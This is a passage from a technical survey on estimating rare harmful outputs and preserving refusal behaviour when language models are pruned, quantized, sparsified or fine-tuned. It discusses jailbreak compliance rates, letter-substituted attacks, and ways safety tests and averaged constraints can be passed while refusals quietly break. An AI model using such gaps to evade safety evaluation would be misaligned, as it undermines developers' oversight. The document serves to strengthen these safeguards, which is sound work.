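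In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model produce a particular token. The model always picks its most probable token, so the randomness comes from the input. To get true values, they ran three small transformers on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

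One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the token and corrects for the bias this search introduces. The other, *activation extrapolation*, does not need to find any such inputs. One version splits the model's final internal state into two parts, assumes that they vary independently, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough for very rare events to appear. Importance sampling performed better than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

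The ranking is less settled than it looked. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method tended to overestimate. The paper also introduced a third method that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the internal states pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six thresholds, the final probability is one in a million. This staged method was less biased than recombination. But when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates, as they probably should be in a safety check, recombination did better because it tended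 to overestimate.

All of this work used models with one, two or four layers, a single output token and artificial inputs. Wu and Hilton's inputs, which Parulekar and Liu reused, consist of tokens drawn independently, unlike the tokens in a real request. A developer cannot yet use these methods to certify a chat model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each request they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it never did so in the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that for the top requests

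−ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line with ln n

where n is the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 typically has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line means that it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase. The worst request in 10,000 should then have an exponent of 2.67, or p = 0.002, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of 1.78, or p = 0.017.

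Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the worst request's probability about a third of the time.

The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of request in deployment as in the test, which attackers who adapt to the model will not do. It also relies on the ten highest values in the test, so chance affects it considerably. It would be useful to draw the line for both the original and the restructured model, because their averages could agree while one line rises more steeply, and the model with the steeper line would fail first at scale.

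### A separate limit for each slice

A test can reject a restructured model after the work is done. A constraint can keep the training from damaging the behaviour in the first place. Draye and colleagues' objective had one limit, on average loss. The natural extension adds a limit for each slice:

minimise Σₗ E|Aₗ| subject to CE ≤ τ and Dₖ ≤ εₖ for every slice k

Dₖ is the KL divergence between the reference and the restructured model on slice k, and εₖ is the amount allowed there. Training then reduces

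Σₗ E|Aₗ| + λ₀ (CE − τ) + Σₖ λₖ (Dₖ − εₖ)

Each multiplier λₖ follows the same rule as before, applied to its own slice. One slice might contain the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests, and another might contain the openings of replies to harmless requests that sound alarming. Others could cover forced starts, long documents and questions that the model should answer with "I don't know".

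An invented example shows what the extra multipliers do. Suppose closing ten attention links would raise both the KL divergence and the loss on refusal openings by 0.02 nats. If such openings make up one token in 30,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0000007 nats. With λ₀ = 3,000, the loss term grows by 0.002, far less than the gain of 10 from closing the links, so training closes them. With a slice multiplier of 1,000, the same change adds a penalty of 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, which exceeds the gain, so the links stay open.

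A slice of one token in a thousand can move by up to 40 nats when a 0.04-nat limit applies only to the average over all tokens, but by at most 0.04 nats when the limit applies to the slice itself. With the limit on the slice, if the reference model refuses with probability 0.99 and every request changes equally, the restructured model's refusal probability cannot drop below about 0.93.

Training has to draw examples for each slice separately, because an ordinary batch of web text would contain almost none. If the model cannot meet a limit, that limit's multiplier grows without bound, from which the engineer can at least infer that the chosen sparsity is incompatible with the behaviour the limit protects.

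The slice limit is still an average, so in the same example the restructured model could completely reverse its refusal on one request in 113, leave the others unchanged, and still meet the limit. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) studies *pointwise* constraints, which apply to each training example. In its safety experiment, the constraints cover safety, while the objective keeps the model close in KL divergence to a reference model on harmless data.

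### Methods that protect refusal

No one appears to have trained a sparse-attention chat model with limits of this kind, but related methods exist for pruning, quantization and fine-tuning.

Patel and colleagues modify a pruning method that selects which channels (columns of a weight matrix) to skip for each batch of prompts. Before pruning, their version runs a small part of the input through a few layers and compares the activity with stored records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity is closer to the harmful records, the model keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts. With 30% of the channels pruned, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the time, compared with 38% under the ordinary method and 32% under random pruning. For Gemma-3-12B, the improvement over the ordinary method was 13%.

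A higher refusal rate alone could mean more over-refusal, so the accuracy of the decisions is more informative. If the unpruned model's decisions are treated as correct, the Llama model got 74% of its decisions right with the new method and 62% with the ordinary one. The paper gives inconsistent rates for wrongly accepted prompts. Its text reports 21.6% for the new method and 35.3% for the ordinary one, while its table reports 25.4% and 31.3%. The new method does better in both, but it still falls well short of preserving the original model's decisions.

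**Quantization.** Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use two reference models, the chat model and the base model it came from. Their objective has the form

KL(chat‖quantized) − α × KL(base‖quantized)

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second pushes the quantized model away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. The method needs only 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no safety data.

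Both weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits. Perplexity was measured on Wikipedia text, and the safety score is accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B: safety score | Qwen2-7B: perplexity | Qwen2-7B: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 7.23 | 62.6 | 7.60 | 69.4 |
| Best earlier method | 8.29 | 57.5 | 8.18 | 66.5 |
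| With the new objective | 8.41 | 60.1 | 8.23 | 66.8 |

The new objective recovered about half of the lost points in Llama but very few in Qwen. In both models it also gave slightly worse perplexity than the earlier method, so an engineer choosing by average loss would have picked the version with the lower safety score. However, the score measures how well a model answers questions about safety, which is a different skill from refusing. It also doesn't measure over-refusal, which could well increase when a model is pushed away from its base version.

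*Q-realign* (2026) also gives quantization a second objective, which is to move the model's internal activity for harmful and harmless inputs further apart. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with keeping the activity close to the original. Because the method deliberately changes the model's safety behaviour, a comparison with the reference model no longer measures success.

Two methods try to preserve refusals during fine-tuning by constraining only the tokens that matter most for them. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) lists the words a safe model typically uses when answering harmful requests, and keeps the model's scores for those words from shifting during training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) adds a KL term that covers only the tokens on which the chat model's confidence differs most from the base model's, and gives the most important ones more weight. Both methods make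 sense if refusal depends on a few opening tokens, but under either one a model can keep its stock phrases and still continue with a harmful answer, or lose refusals that it words differently.

The choice of training text may be a simpler way to protect refusal. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of harmless questions, one with answers written by people and the other with the model's own answers. The model was much less harmful after training on its own answers than on the human ones, though slightly more harmful than before fine-tuning. In recovery training, the reference model can generate the answers, as it did for Dhoka and colleagues' pruned models.

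### Where constraints and tests fall short

A constraint protects only the behaviour its examples cover. In early experiments, *Every Sample Counts* took its safety constraints from the PKU-SafeRLHF-30k dataset and found that they did not generalise. The final version used BeaverTails, which has 330,000 labelled prompt-reply pairs in 14 categories of harm. More data helps with harms that someone has thought of, but it helps less with requests in an unfamiliar form, such as the letter-substituted text that Li and colleagues used.

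A test also loses value once engineers train for it. If the constraint and the test use the same requests, a model can pass by learning those requests. Patel and colleagues tested on prompts they had not used for the stored records, but the prompts for both came from the same dataset, so the separation was only partial. A stronger design would have someone else write the test requests and keep them secret until training is over. Engineers also learn something about the test from each failed attempt, so an engineer who tries twenty versions and ships the first one to pass needs fresh requests to confirm the result.

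Random variation in training also makes methods harder to compare. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the share of 440 unsafe requests that Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model at a temperature of 0.7 also varied, generally more than repeated tests of the model before fine-tuning. A researcher with only one run of each method could easily rank two methods in the wrong order.

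The McNemar test does not account for variation between restructuring runs, because it treats the two models as fixed and only the prompts as random. That is appropriate for deciding whether to release one particular set of weights. Showing that a restructuring method preserves refusal requires several runs, with the spread between runs reported alongside the average. A developer who restructures a new version of the model every month and hopes to rely on last month's test also needs this evidence.

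A restructured model that perfectly copies its reference model also copies that model's faults. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, point out that equally accurate models can agree on an answer and all be wrong. They compared an ideal system for sending doubtful decisions to a human expert with one that uses fewer resources. The second system counts as matching the ideal one even when both make the same mistake and neither alerts the expert. Likewise, a KL constraint on harmless prompts that sound alarming would preserve the heavy over-refusal of Dhoka and colleagues' original Qwen2.5-1.5B.

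One remedy is to apply the KL constraint only to replies that people have checked and approved, and to use one-sided limits elsewhere, so that over-refusal may fall but not rise. A test report should also give both models' actual rates as well as the difference between them. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of jailbreak prompts in Kaya's test, and a restructured model can be equivalent to such a reference and still be unsafe to release.
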